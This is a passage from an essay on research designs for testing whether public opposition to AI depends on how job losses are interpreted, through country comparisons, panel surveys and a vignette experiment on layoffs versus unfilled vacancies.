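Canada could be a test of Jedlička's claim that interpretation matters more than measured harm. Statistics Canada finds little effect on hiring, so the claim would gain support if Canadians mobilise against AI as strongly as the French do. If protest instead follows the size of the hiring gap from country to country, interpretation matters less than Jedlička thinks. And if the gap keeps widening in the United States and young people neither organise nor vote differently, the case for a quiet loss of leverage becomes much stronger.

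If people didn't protest, it might be because they hadn't lost any leverage. Researchers would first have to show that leverage had fallen, for example by comparing how much output a strike stops before and after a company adopts AI. They would also have to distinguish people who hadn't noticed the loss from people who had given up on resisting it. Surveys could help by asking the same young job-seekers every few months whether they think AI has affected their chances, whom they blame, and whether they think protest would work.

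An experiment could test whether people resist being replaced by AI more when it involves layoffs. Researchers could tell one group that a company had dismissed 100 employees and replaced them with AI, and tell another that it had used AI instead of filling 100 vacancies. If both groups were equally willing to sign a petition or support a new law, the absence of layoffs would matter less than the quiet-loss view implies. A third group could read that the company had announced in advance that it would stop hiring. If this group were nearly as angry as the one told about dismissals, a law requiring large employers to publish such plans would give opponents a specific decision and date to respond to, which they now lack.
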